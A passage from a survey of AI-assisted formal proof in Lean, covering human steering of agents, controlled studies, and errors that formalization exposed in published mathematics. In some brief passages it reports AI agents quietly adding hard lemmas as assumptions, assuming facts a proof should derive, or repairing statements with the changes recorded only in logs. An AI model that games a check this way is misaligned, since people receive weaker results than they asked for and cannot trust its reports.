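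These results are also much weaker than "proved in Lean" suggests. Mathlib lacks most of the theory behind the two theorems, so the successful files often assume the deep analytic facts as axioms, and Lean checked only that the theorems follow from them.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also wrote a polished but wrong proof of each theorem and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 whether it was correct. One proof applied an identity to a function outside the class for which it holds. The other treated the size of an error as linear, as if the size of a sum equalled the sum of the sizes. Both models rejected both proofs and found the planted mistakes. These four correct verdicts are encouraging, but the test included no sound proofs, so a model that rejected everything would have done equally well.

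### Where people had to step in: the Grothendieck constant

In all these projects somebody already knew a proof. Guidance is different when nobody does, and the most detailed record of such a case concerns the Grothendieck constant. Many optimization problems ask for the best way to assign +1 or −1 to each of a large number of items, which is very hard to compute. A standard trick replaces each sign with a vector, which makes the problem easy but can overestimate the answer. The Grothendieck constant is the largest factor by which the trick can overestimate it. Its exact value is unknown, and in early 2026 mathematicians knew only that it lay between about 1.677 and 1.782.

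*Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant* (Li, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that worked on the constant from 16 June to 24 July. A reasoning model developed the mathematics and a coding agent ran the computations. People steered the agents without stopping the work by writing instructions into a shared file that the agents read from time to time. They wrote about 40 instructions over about 240 sessions. The proof was not in Lean. The team verified the main result themselves, using rigorous computer arithmetic for the numerical parts.

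Three interventions led to the result:

- **Session 18:** The system had been trying to lower the upper bound. Six different approaches had failed against the same obstacle, and it was starting a seventh. The team told it to stop and prove that the obstacle is unavoidable, which would raise the *lower* bound.
- **Around session 55:** The system had a proof in two dimensions and had spent 14 sessions on partial extensions to higher ones. The team told it to stop refining the two-dimensional case and spend several sessions on theory alone.
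- **Shortly afterwards:** The system had found a whole family of possible bounds and was inclined to pursue the strongest. The team told it to finish one that it could fully prove.

The idea that solved the problem came from the AI, one session after the switch to theory. Each method of turning vectors back into signs has two characteristic numbers, *b*₁ and *b*₃. The system looked for a linear inequality between them and settled on *b*₃ ≥ 2*b*₁ − 11/6. If two methods satisfy a linear inequality, so does any average of them. The earlier attempts had lacked this property. The inequality caps the performance of every method at 11/12. By a theorem of Assaf Naor and Oded Regev, a cap of Γ gives a lower bound of π/(2Γ), here 6π/11, or about 1.714.

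The first intervention contained no new mathematics. The problem statement had already suggested the same strategy, and the system had collected the evidence for it, but the system was not good at noticing that it should change course. Li and colleagues left almost all the technical work to the AI and mostly gave it instructions about priorities. Alpöge steered the search for the Riemann proof partly in this way, but also contributed a mathematical idea.

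People also had to intervene in what the system remembered. In session 4 it built a fast numerical test and noted that the scores were only good for exploration. That warning was lost as the system repeatedly rewrote its summary, and in session 44 one of the scores became the new record for the upper bound. It took 25 days to discover the mistake and withdraw the record. A criterion that would have exposed the mistake had been proved in session 8, but it was lost too. If each record had required a Lean proof, the kernel would have rejected this one, but that check would not have shown that the system should abandon its seventh approach.

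### When does a plan help, and when does it get in the way?

The same group later came closest to a controlled test of a human plan. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (Li, Saha and colleagues, 2026) starts from published proofs whose intermediate estimates are looser than necessary. People set up a partial blueprint in Lean that shows which estimates matter, and an AI agent tried to tighten those estimates.

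A calculation of π illustrates the method. If a regular polygon with 2ⁿ⁺² sides is inscribed in a circle of radius 1, half its perimeter is slightly less than π. The plan shows that the error is less than κ/4ⁿ, where κ = 4/*c* and *c* comes from the estimate sin *x* > *x* − *x*³/*c*. Mathlib has this estimate for *c* = 4, which gives κ = 1. If the agent proves it for *c* = 6, κ falls to ⅔ and the rest of the plan doesn't change.

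The test covered the Grothendieck constant and the Korenblum constant, a radius that matters when comparing the sizes of functions on a disk. Each set-up had at least as much time and computing budget as the full system.

| Set-up | Error constant in the Grothendieck proof (start: 1, lower is better) | Bound on the Korenblum constant (start: 0.35646, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Human plan and full agent system | 0.0000025 | 0.35658 |
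| Human plan, one model that sees its errors | 0.004 | 0.35648 |
| Human plan, separate single attempts | 0.071 | No improvement |
| No plan, full agent system | No improvement | No improvement |

Without the plan, the agent still had the same research papers and could assume the published bound. For the Korenblum constant it wrote 5,646 lines of valid Lean, but it spent its budget trying to rebuild the structure the plan would have supplied. The information was available either way, so the benefit came from having the argument laid out in a form the agent could work on. There was only one run per set-up, and a longer run might have rebuilt the plan and continued from there.

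More guidance did not always help the agent. It did best when Li and colleagues gave it one small component at a time and let it assume the background facts. When they gave it the entire structure of the proof at once, it drifted towards overly general goals, tried to prove background facts that the proof did not depend on, or got stuck repairing irrelevant parts.

A good plan can also limit what the prover finds. The agent had to keep the structure of the proof when it raised the lower bound for the Korenblum constant from 0.3554 to 0.356565. Frank Wikström has since reached 0.4263 by a different method, which the agent could not have found by tightening the proof it was given. For the Grothendieck constant, the agent lowered the upper bound by 10⁻¹⁷ under a fixed plan, while other approaches have since lowered it by about 0.002. Li and colleagues wanted improvements that people could follow,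 so it was reasonable to accept this limit.

None of these studies deliberately gave a prover a wrong plan to measure the damage, but the accidental cases suggest that the damage depends on what the prover may change. Numina-Lean-Agent can repair a false lemma itself, which is quick, but somebody then has to notice that the lemma has changed. LeanMarathon's workers must report the problem and leave the statement unchanged. Prove2Me never changes a published statement, but an agent can submit a proof that the statement is false. Prove2Me's rule seems the safest for the statements people care about, because it turns the error into a checked result instead of a correction that people might miss.

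## Do people formalize better or faster with AI?

The comparisons so far varied what people gave to an AI prover. To test whether AI helps people formalize, researchers have to give them proofs to formalize and control whether they may use AI. In the clearest experiment of this kind, held in the summer of 2025, participants got more formalizations right with AI, but there was no clear difference in how long they took. Coding agents, which write and repair whole files on their own, became popular soon afterwards. The evidence on working with agents is weaker, since most of it comes from single projects without a comparison.

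### An experiment with seven people

The experiment in *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) ran from 26 May to 11 August 2025. Eight people completed it, but the researchers excluded one who had not recorded the videos separately. The other seven knew at least basic Lean. Three called themselves beginners and four called themselves advanced or expert.

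Each participant received six problems with written proofs and had to formalize both the statement and the proof. They did three problems in one week and three in the next. In one week they could use any AI tool, and in the other they had only a text editor, Lean and ordinary web search. Collins and colleagues chose the order at random and matched the two sets of problems for difficulty. The participants recorded over 80 hours of video of their screens.

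| Problem | Main difficulty in Lean |
|---|---|
| Solve 12*x* ≡ 9 (mod 15) | Deciding how to express the set of answers |
| Prove a statement about two differentiable functions | Little, for anyone who recognized it as Cauchy's mean value theorem, which is in Mathlib |
| Count the sequences that obey a certain divisibility rule | Many small facts about finite sets |
| Find an angle in a triangle | Proving that a helper point exists, which looks obvious in a drawing |
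| Show that an open part of a Baire space is also a Baire space | Unpacking definitions from topology |
| Count the ways to cover a 2 × 3 board with two dominoes and two single squares | Stating the problem at all |

A formalization counted as correct only if both the statement and the proof were right. On the first problem, one participant proved that every solution has the form 5*n* + 2 but not that every number of this form is a solution. The grader marked this wrong because it was only half the answer. Nobody solved the triangle problem, with or without AI.

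### How much can 42 attempts show?

Access to AI raised the chance of a correct formalization by 0.30, or 30 percentage points. Collins and colleagues could not safely compare two plain averages, because nobody did the same problem both ways. If a strong participant happened to get easier problems in the week with AI, the AI would look better than it was. They therefore used a statistical model, called a mixed-effects model, that splits the chance of success into parts:

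*chance of success = baseline + adjustment for the person + adjustment for the problem + effect of AI, if allowed*

The model estimates these parts from all 42 attempts together. Someone who does well in both weeks gets a positive adjustment, and a problem that almost everybody fails gets a negative one. The effect of AI is the average difference that remains after these adjustments. The adjustments were typically about 0.20 for people and 0.28 for problems, so the problem mattered more than the person working on it.

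The 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from 0.10 to 0.50. With 21 attempts in each condition, that is two to ten extra correct formalizations, with an estimate of about six. AI probably helped these seven people, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

Even that interval may be too narrow, because the model assumes that AI helps everyone by the same amount, and seven people are too few to check this. Collins and colleagues also note that permission to use tools may have encouraged some participants to use AI when they otherwise would not have.

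The result for time is much less informative. Attempts with AI took an estimated 6.6 minutes longer, but the interval runs from 44 minutes shorter to 57 minutes longer. The recordings average roughly two hours per attempt, so the data are compatible with AI making the work much faster or much slower, and they are not evidence that it has no effect on speed. The times also include failed attempts, so somebody who gave up early counts as fast.

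### Three working styles

Collins and colleagues watched some of the recordings and saw three ways of working. Five participants wrote most of the Lean themselves and used AI for autocompletion or to look up lemmas. On the domino problem, an expert and a beginner from this group used GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the user types. Both regularly rejected its suggestions, and both solved the problem.

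One participant left nearly everything to AI. This person pasted the problem about 12*x* ≡ 9 into ChatGPT and Claude and spent an hour copying out their code and pasting error messages back in. Later, the participant told Copilot to "finish this" and accepted seven of its eight answers within five minutes. The formalization was correct, though the participant apologized in a comment for how ugly it was, and it took about three times the average for that problem.

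This participant solved only one of the six problems, and did so with AI. Their working style may not explain the low score, since they had little experience with Lean or mathematics and also failed all three problems in the week without AI. AI may have helped them solve one problem instead of none.

The seventh participant used nine tools during the study and switched between them constantly. On the same problem, they had one tool translate the statement, asked two others for tactics and code, and had Claude rewrite a passage. Then they deleted almost all of the AI's code and wrote a much simpler proof, mostly by hand, with the tactic `omega`. That code may still have helped them see what a short proof would look like.

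### What people wanted in late 2025

Collins and colleagues also ran a survey from 27 October to 25 November 2025. They kept 31 of 40 responses, excluding people who had no experience of formalization or gave no substantial answers. The main questions were open-ended, and they sorted the answers by theme. Not everyone answered every question, so results are usually based on 27 responses.

| What respondents wrote | Share | Base |
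|---|---|---|
| Want AI to automate core parts of formalization | 70.3% | 27 who described the workflow they want |
| Mention using AI to discover proofs | 40.7% | The same 27 |
| Want to keep creative or strategic control while using AI | 66.7% | The same 27 |
| Never want to use AI | 14.8% | The same 27 |
| Want every part of formalization automated | 33.3% | Those who mentioned AI in formalization |
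| Complain that AI is unreliable | 73.3% | Those who sometimes or always use it, apparently 15 people |
| Complain about problems specific to formalization, such as code in the wrong style | 18.5% | 27 who described their frustrations |

Of the 27 people, 22 (81.5%) either want to keep control or never want AI. Collins and colleagues report 81.7%, but the counts give 81.5%. Patel and colleagues quote the 81.7% figure.

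These percentages count what people chose to mention, so someone who did not bring up AI for discovering proofs was not necessarily against it. The sample is also small and probably unusual, since the researchers recruited through the social network X, mathematics departments and professors who teach Lean. But it is clear enough that most respondents wanted AI to do the tedious parts while they made the decisions themselves.

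Unreliability was the main complaint, both among people who used AI and among those who avoided it. Participants in the experiment also complained in their closing questionnaire about tactics that did not exist and confident answers that were wrong. One said that the tools mostly could not prove "even very simple things", despite strong results in research benchmarks.

That complaint is badly out of date. Both studies predate the spread of coding agents, and only four survey respondents said they used Claude Code. Today's agents can formalize research papers, so the 0.30 is weak evidence of how much AI would help the same people now. People may still prefer to keep control when they use newer tools, but nobody seems to have repeated the survey.

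### A textbook reader and an agent

An agent can now do an entire textbook exercise, so anyone who wants to learn from it must decide what to leave to the agent. Rado Kirov, a software manager, describes facing this choice in *Leaning on AI* (2026). He was working through the Lean companion to Terence Tao's real analysis textbook, which states the exercises in Lean and leaves the proofs as `sorry`. He had done several chapters by hand, lost momentum, and turned to Claude Code in February 2026. Two agents completed three sections in a weekend, while Kirov spent at most two hours at the computer. The agents also flagged odd Lean statements, and when he compared these with the book, he found that some were typos.

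Two later exercises show in more detail where a person intervened. Both concern series like 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …, which converge only because positive and negative terms partly cancel. Riemann proved that one can reorder such a series to reach any total *L*. One adds positive terms until the sum passes *L*, then negative terms until it falls below *L*, and repeats.

The companion splits this proof into ten gaps. Kirov was tired and let Claude fill them all, which it did in about a day without his help. But he wanted to understand the theorem, so at the weekend he read the book's outline and sketched his own reasons for nine of the ten steps. He told Claude to rewrite the proof wherever it differed from his sketch. For the tenth step he needed an explanation in words, which he worked through on paper before reading the Lean version. In *Human Intuition, AI Formalization* (2026), he writes that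 he could roughly follow the resulting proof of over 300 lines and was willing to vouch for it.

The next exercise was to reorder the series so that its sum grows without limit. Kirov suggested adding positive terms until the sum passes 1, then one negative term, then positive terms until it passes 2, then another negative term, and so on. Claude turned this into Lean over the next 30 to 60 minutes but got stuck on why the negative terms don't pull the sum back too far, which the sketch hadn't explained. Kirov happened to be watching and explained that the original series converges, so its terms, including the negative ones, shrink towards zero. The whole session took two to three hours and produced another 300 lines.

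Kirov estimates that a proof of this length took at least ten times as long by hand. This is a guess from memory, but a plausible one. The speedup also depends on whose time one counts. The first proof took Claude about a day and Kirov almost no time, but Kirov then spent part of a weekend understanding it. So Claude saves much more time for someone who only needs the code than for someone who wants to learn the mathematics.

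### How much time do agents save in research?

*Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (Ilin, 2026) gives the best record of how much time a person spent formalizing research mathematics with AI. Its theorem describes a plasma that has settled into a steady state. The theorem was new, and Mathlib lacked even the definitions needed to state it. In March 2026, Ilin supervised Claude Code and the prover Aristotle for about 50 hours over ten days and wrote no code. The finished project has 10,445 lines of Lean, or about 200 for each hour of supervision.

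For comparison, *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) estimates, based on interviews with Mathlib contributors, that an experienced person writes 150 to 250 lines a day. By that measure, Ilin got roughly a day's worth of expert code from each hour of supervision. The true time saving is probably smaller, because AI-written proofs tend to be longer than necessary. Ilin's agent had to delete about 3,000 lines of dead code at the end.

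When a lemma was hard, the agent tended to add it to the main theorem as an assumption, and after four days the theorem had 42 assumptions. Much of the supervision consisted of Ilin telling the agent to prove these facts instead. The final version has 12 assumptions.

The 50 hours also leave out a review that proved necessary. After Ilin announced the result, the Mathlib maintainer Sébastien Gouëzel found a mistake in one line. The code required functions to be analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near every point. Ilin had meant to require only the weaker condition that they can be differentiated any number of times. The repair was easy and even made the theorem stronger, but neither Ilin nor the AI had noticed the problem in ten days. A fair measurement of speed would include the time experts spend checking definitions.

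Tao's experience suggests that reading the proofs can become the slowest part of formalization when AI writes them. According to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026), a secondhand account, Tao posted in June that AI was finishing almost every task in a number theory project within hours, while volunteers had needed weeks to claim and finish such tasks. The AI's proofs were hundreds of lines longer than human ones, and reading and organizing them had become the bottleneck. The weeks include the time a task waited for a volunteer, so the comparison overstates how much faster the work itself became.

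The same caution applies to Anthropic's 11-day formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard's human-led project has been running since 2024. But the projects and their teams are different, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

One timed comparison with an agent measures how much time a person saves the AI, so it does not show whether people formalize faster with AI. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* describes running the agent Archon on two copies of an unfinished project, one of which included a written plan from a human supervisor. Archon finished in 2 hours 12 minutes with the plan and 3 hours 43 minutes without it. This was a single pair of runs, and Archon kept its own approach instead of following the suggested route, though it borrowed some intermediate results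 from the plan.

Software could make it easy to collect better measurements. Patel and colleagues have a system, Lea, that records whether the mathematician or the agent made each change to the code. They have not yet compared it with other tools in a controlled study.

### Do people learn from it?

Kirov thinks the answer depends on what one wants to learn. He sees no value in memorizing the names of Mathlib's theorems, so he is happy to leave that to an agent. He would probably have learned more about Lean by writing the proofs himself, but did not think this was worth ten times the effort. The two exercises offer slight evidence that he learned some of the mathematics while working with Claude. He had been unable to do the second because he had not understood the first, but after working through the first proof with Claude, he found the idea for the second on his own.

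Kirov also learned from writing instructions for the agent. To get cleaner proofs, he had to explain what "clean" meant, which he had never needed to do when working alone. For instance, he had to specify that the agent should not use `omega` on a step with real mathematical content.

In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) studied a larger group, 23 students in a university linear algebra course, who wrote their proofs in ordinary language rather than Lean. The LeanSide system translated each step into Lean, tried to prove it, and turned the result into feedback in words. Students could then revise and resubmit.

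The students submitted 137 proofs. Of 87 revisions made after feedback, about 59% brought real progress. In about 29%, the students got stuck or took an unhelpful direction. In the rest, they suspected that the feedback was wrong and resubmitted the proof or added detail. No group worked without the system, so some students might have improved just as much by rereading their own work.

LeanSide's feedback was better at locating mistakes than at explaining them. Expert reviewers judged that 61 of 97 error messages about individual steps identified the mistake as a human helper would. In other cases, Lean failed on a low-level detail that the student had never thought about. Such accurate but hard-to-understand messages caused 16 of the 25 cases in which students got stuck or sidetracked. LeanSide also wrongly faulted 15 of the 56 fully correct proofs. Students were good at recognizing unjustified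 criticism, usually because they could judge a single step themselves.

Students who doubted their own proof gained little confidence from a "verified" label alone. They became more confident when they went through the steps and saw that LeanSide had checked what they meant. Most got nothing extra from reading the Lean code, but its comments helped three of them. One discovered that a step the system had accepted was true only because both sides were zero, not for the reason the student had in mind.

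## What mistakes has formal checking found in informal proofs?

When LeanSide rejects a student's step, the student has to work out whether the step is wrong or the prover was too weak to prove it. Anyone who formalizes a paper or textbook faces the same question, and often the step is wrong. In a mailing-list exchange with Paulson, Manuel Eberl wrote that formalizing any non-trivial written proof will probably uncover mistakes, gaps or missing cases, and that this was at most a slight exaggeration. Most of the documented problems are easy to repair, but a few have invalidated published results.

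### How a false step shows up in Lean

Suppose a paper claims that two integers with the same square are equal. The proof takes two sentences. If *a*² = *b*², then (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*) = 0. Since *a* + *b* is not zero, *a* − *b* must be, so *a* = *b*. As a skeleton in Lean, the argument looks like this:

```lean
theorem eq_of_squares (a b : Int) (h : a * a = b * b) :
    a = b := by
  have product : (a - b) * (a + b) = 0 := by
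    sorry
  have nonzero : a + b ≠ 0 := by
    sorry
  cases Int.mul_eq_zero.mp product with
  | inl h1 => omega
  | inr h2 => exact absurd h2 nonzero
```

Lean accepts the last three lines, so the theorem follows if somebody can fill the two gaps. The first is school algebra. At the second, the panel shows this goal:

```
a b : Int
h : a * a = b * b
product : (a - b) * (a + b) = 0
⊢ a + b ≠ 0
```

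The goal *a* + *b* ≠ 0 has no correct proof, because *a* = 1 and *b* = −1 satisfy every hypothesis above the `⊢` and their sum is 0. A reader can easily skim past the words "since *a* + *b* is not zero", but in Lean somebody has to prove that claim.

### Is the step false, or is the prover too weak?

A false goal and a true but difficult one look the same at first, because every attempt fails. The kernel rejects faulty proofs, but it does not report that a goal has no proof. The most decisive test is to look for a counterexample and prove the opposite:

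```lean
theorem not_nonzero :
    ¬ ∀ a b : Int, a * a = b * b → a + b ≠ 0 := by
  intro h
  exact h 1 (-1) (by decide) (by decide)
```

Once Lean has accepted this, there is no point in trying a stronger prover on the original goal.

Another test is to add a hypothesis and see whether the goal closes. If *a* and *b* are both positive, `omega` proves that their sum is not zero. The paper may be about positive numbers only, so somebody has to check the text. This test is easy to misuse, because adding the goal itself, *a* + *b* ≠ 0, as a hypothesis would also close it, but we would learn nothing from that.

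AI provers sometimes add assumptions they should not. *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that formalized 20 papers on mathematical optimization. The system may add an assumption to a statement only after repeated failed attempts, and only if its planning agent has identified what is missing. Four experts compared the results with the papers. They accepted an added assumption if the rest of the paper supported it, but not if it narrowed the original claim. By this standard, 21 of the 494 statements were unfaithful, although all the code compiled. In one of these, the system had assumed key facts that the proof was supposed to derive.

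How much a failed proof reveals about a step depends on the prover. LeanSide uses a fast, fairly weak one so that students don't have to wait. Guo and colleagues report that, among the steps LeanSide had translated faithfully, it rejected 40 of the 1,020 correct ones and 94 of the 95 incorrect ones. About three in ten rejected steps were therefore correct, even though the prover rejected only 4% of correct steps, because most steps in student proofs are correct. With the same error rates, that share would be higher for a published paper, where errors should be rarer.

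The error may also be in the translation. *AI4SLT* (2026), about a Lean library for statistical learning theory, describes three false statements that had survived several rounds of the AI's own review. One used a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve, which works if the curve only falls, but this curve could also rise. For each one, the agent kept reporting a `sorry` and proposed increasingly drastic rewrites of the proof. A person found the problem by constructing counterexamples. *AI4SLT* recommends rechecking the statement when a `sorry` persists.

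A Lean theorem translated from a correct textbook can still be unprovable. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), agents often missed assumptions that the book had introduced far from where it used them. This became clear only when an agent later tried to prove the resulting theorems. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of open problems stated in Lean, distinguishes between translators' mistakes, conventions the source leaves unstated, and real errors in the literature. Some of the errors in the literature, usually typos, are introduced when one paper copies a problem from another.

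### From misprints to false theorems

The errors that remain after these tests vary greatly in how serious they are. The example of the two squares can illustrate each grade:

| Grade | What the paper might contain | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Misprint | (*a* − *b*)(*a* − *b*) = 0 where the second factor should have a plus sign | Correct the sign |
| Missing edge case | The theorem is for numbers from 0 upwards, but *a* + *b* ≠ 0 fails when both are 0 | Treat that case separately |
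| Missing hypothesis | The numbers must be positive, but the theorem does not say so | Add the condition |
| False lemma, true theorem | The theorem is for positive numbers, but the proof cites a lemma that *uv* = 0 always implies *u* = 0 | Find a correct lemma or a new proof |
| False theorem | The theorem is meant for all integers | Weaken the claim to *a* = *b* or *a* = −*b* |

The grades overlap, since a theorem with a missing edge case is strictly speaking false. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) lists 18 flawed statements in a benchmark for translation into Lean, several of which were already false in the source text. One fails for the trivial subgroup, which contains only the identity element. Two others, about the compactness of a product of two spaces, fail if one space is empty and the other is not compact. Few specialists would call these errors serious.

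The number of errors counted depends on how one classifies such cases. The system in *PaperFormalizer* (2026), which helps authors check their own papers, reports an error only when it has a counterexample that meets the paper's assumptions. If a result fails only in trivial cases, such as an empty class, the system adds a condition to rule them out and does not count an error.

### Tao's small case and Roby's lemma

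In 2023 Terence Tao found a missing edge case in his own paper on symmetric means (Tao, 2023). The *k*-th symmetric mean *s*ₖ of *n* numbers is the average of all products of *k* of them. For three numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, *s*₂ is (*ab* + *ac* + *bc*)/3. If none of the numbers is negative, then *s*₁ ≥ √*s*₂ ≥ ∛*s*₃, and so on, by Maclaurin's classical inequality.

This breaks down for negative numbers. The numbers 1 and −1 have *s*₁ = 0 but *s*₂ = −1, so a small first mean does not force the second to be small. Tao proved that two neighbouring means together do control all later ones, up to a constant *C*. For 1 ≤ *k* < *l* ≤ *n*, the inequality is

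|*s*ₗ|^(1/*l*) ≤ *C* · max( (*l*/*k*)^(1/2) |*s*ₖ|^(1/*k*), (*l*/(*k*+1))^(1/2) |*s*ₖ₊₁|^(1/(*k*+1)) )

While formalizing page 6, Tao (2023) noticed that an expression in the proof, ½ log((*n* − 1)/(*n* − *k* − 1)), is undefined when *n* = 3 and *k* = 2, because the denominator is then 0. On paper, it is natural to think of *n* as large and not try the smallest values. In Lean, applying a rule for fractions or logarithms often requires a proof that a denominator is not zero or that a quantity is positive, so the small cases are hard to avoid.

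The slip did not invalidate the theorem, because the original argument still worked for *n* ≥ 8 and Tao could handle smaller *n* directly, though with a worse constant. Three days after announcing the slip, Tao had formalized the repaired section, at about an hour per line. The whole project took perhaps a hundred hours over a month. It also produced an explicit constant, which Tao reported at the end as *C* = 160*e*⁷, or about 175,000.

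The human-led Fermat project ran into a more serious problem in 2024, with divided powers. In ordinary algebra one can form *x*ⁿ/*n*!, but in a number system where some prime *p* equals 0, *p*! is also 0 and one cannot divide by it. A system of divided powers instead supplies elements γₙ(*x*) that behave like *x*ⁿ/*n*!, and in particular *n*! times γₙ(*x*) is *x*ⁿ. Crystalline cohomology, a theory that number theorists have used for decades, is built on such systems.

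Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández were formalizing this theory from the literature when they got stuck on a key lemma in work by Norbert Roby from the 1960s. They found that the error was in Roby's argument, not in their Lean code. Later work relied on the lemma, so an established theory had a gap near its foundations. Kevin Buzzard, who told the story on the Xena blog that December, never doubted that someone could repair it, because a false result would have caused contradictions long before. Experts found another argument, and the theory stands. In *Formalizing Fermat*, Buzzard (2025) counts the holes the project found in "old mathematics" among its unexpected consequences.

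Buzzard's confidence was reasonable, but it was only about the results. People test a widely used theorem whenever they apply it, but decades may pass without anyone checking every line of its written proof.

### A false theorem about two Higgs fields

In physics, formalization has shown a main theorem to be false. The two-Higgs-doublet model extends the Standard Model of particle physics by adding a second Higgs field. Its potential assigns an energy to each configuration of the two fields, and it is stable if this energy never falls below some fixed level. A widely cited 2006 paper by Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel gave a condition for stability. Tooby-Smith (2026) proved in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* that the condition is not sufficient.

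The potential can be written as

*V* = *K*₀ *J*₂(**k**) + *K*₀² *J*₄(**k**)

where *K*₀ measures the overall size of the fields and the vector **k**, of length at most 1, describes their relative configuration. The 2006 paper claimed that the potential is stable exactly when, for every **k**, either *J*₄ is positive, or *J*₄ is zero and *J*₂ is not negative. This sounds right. For a fixed **k**, *V* is a quadratic in *K*₀, and the condition guarantees that it has a lowest value. But stability requires one floor for all **k** together.

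In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, *J*₂ is *k*₂, the second component of **k**, and *J*₄ is (1 − *k*₁)². The counterexample meets the 2006 condition because *J*₄ is zero only at *k*₁ = 1, where *k*₂ must also be zero. When *J*₂ is negative, the lowest value of the quadratic is −*J*₂²/(4*J*₄). For **k** = (cos θ, −sin θ, 0), this equals −1/(4 tan²(θ/2)).

| Angle θ | Lowest value of the potential |
|---|---|
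| 90° | −0.25 |
| 10° | −33 |
| 1° | −3,283 |
| 0° | 0 |

Each direction has its own lower bound, but these bounds decrease without limit as θ approaches zero. Tooby-Smith's corrected condition requires that *J*₄ is never negative and that there is a single number *c* for which *J*₂² is at most 4*cJ*₄ wherever *J*₂ is negative. Lean has checked the counterexample and the new condition.

Tooby-Smith found this error without extensive use of AI, having chosen the paper because it looked easy to formalize and likely to be correct, and having expected a routine exercise. The practical effect is probably small, because the error affects only potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable, and many physicists analyse only the *J*₄ part. The European Physical Journal C published a *Correction* (2026) to the original paper on 6 July.

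Tooby-Smith finds it worrying that such an early attempt to formalize a physics paper turned up a false theorem. One paper cannot establish an error rate, but Tooby-Smith was not looking for an error, so finding one is better evidence of how common errors are than finding one in a paper already under suspicion.

### What AI provers have found in books and papers

With AI provers, a project can work through far more literature, and mistakes turn up along the way. The classification of finite simple groups is spread over hundreds of papers and books. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FormaTheoria*, describe an AI system that formalized large parts of it in about seven months. They give four examples of defects in the sources:

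| Source | Defect | How it came to light | Who corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two books on the odd order theorem | The same misprint in a definition, with one group in place of another | The prover failed repeatedly | A person |
| Huppert's textbook | A divisor in the wrong one of two conditions in Dickson's theorem | The prover found counterexamples | A person |
| Peterfalvi's book on the odd order theorem | A lemma omits the condition that a certain number is odd | Log review, after an agent had already repaired it | The AI |
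| A paper by Higman | A list of elements runs one too far | Log review, after the prover had already repaired it | The AI |

Correcting the misprint took the most human effort, because the prover only reported failure. A person had to read the proof that used the definition and infer what the definition should have been. The second book did not help because it contained the same mistake.

The error in Huppert's textbook was easier to recognize. Dickson's theorem lists the subgroups of a family of matrix groups, and the misplaced divisor makes the list wrong even in small cases. For example, one group with 360 elements has a six-element subgroup that the printed conditions leave out. The prover's counterexamples showed that the statement was false, and a person worked out which condition the divisor belonged in.

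The count of four errors is incomplete. Nie and colleagues report every case that needed a person, but the system recorded its automatic repairs only in its logs, and a later search may have missed some. As AI provers get better at repairing mistakes in the literature while they work, people will notice fewer errors unless the software reports each repair separately.

Kenneth Shum is formalizing his own probability textbook, which contains 127 theorems. In *From Lecture Notes to Lean*, Shum (2026) reports that an AI agent flagged Theorem 1.2 and produced a counterexample. The theorem is about the Riemann–Stieltjes integral, which adds up values of a function *f* weighted by the changes in a second function α. It stated that if *f* is integrable from *a* to *c* and from *c* to *b*, then it is integrable from *a* to *b*.

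This can fail, for example, when *f* is 0 before *c* and 1 from *c* onwards, and α is 0 up to and including *c* and 1 after it. From *a* to *c*, α never changes, so the integral is 0. From *c* to *b*, *f* is always 1 and α rises by 1, so the integral is 1. To integrate over the whole range, one divides it into small pieces, multiplies the change in α across each piece by a value of *f* taken anywhere in that piece, and adds the results. If *c* lies inside a piece, that piece contributes 0 or 1 depending on where one takes the value, however small the pieces are, so the sums need not settle on one number.

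A general assumption elsewhere in the book rules out such functions, but Theorem 1.2 does not state it. In Shum's workflow, a suspected error in the book goes to the author, who decides whether to record a correction.

*Beyond the Library* (2026) reports explicit counterexamples to a lemma, as stated, in a published proof by Pham. The published argument for a later bound relies on that lemma, so it does not work in general. The bound may still be true. The Lean version assumes it as an axiom and proves everything else.

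*PaperFormalizer* gives the clearest counts, from three papers by its own developers. In a paper on estimating the effects of treatments in extreme events, five of seven results did not hold as printed. In one on neural causal models, 15 of 29 needed some revision, and two minor results were false beyond repair. All twelve results in a paper on optimal transport were correct as printed. In total, 20 of the 48 results had problems, but not all from separate mistakes. The problems in the first paper came from two faulty results that others depended on, although some of the dependent proofs also had errors of their own.

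An AI reviewer found all five faulty results in the first paper by reading it, before the system wrote any Lean code. The work in Lean raised four further questions that the paper left open, such as whether a certain constant could depend on the sample size, and only the authors could answer them. Lean then confirmed that the repaired versions of all seven results were correct.

### Taylor's checkpoints

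These mistakes were all found after the proofs had been written, but Mitchell Taylor also uses Lean while still working on a paper. Taylor explains that a paper of more than 100 pages on partial differential equations typically divides into five or six nearly independent parts, such as the linear theory and the energy estimates. Writing such a paper is stressful because all the parts have to fit together at the end, and a mistake in one can undermine the rest.

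Taylor and colleagues therefore formalize parts along the way as "checkpoints". Once one part is secure, they can take bigger risks in the next. They also lose less work if a goal fails. If an estimate turns out to need an extra hypothesis, they can still look for another estimate before writing fifty pages that rely on the first.

A checkpoint protects the later parts only if its Lean statement is the one they use. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor describe a game that Taylor's group made up to practise reading such statements. A language model produces two Lean versions of a theorem, one taken from Mathlib and one with a subtle error. Players have to say which is which and find the error.

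### Jumps in student proofs

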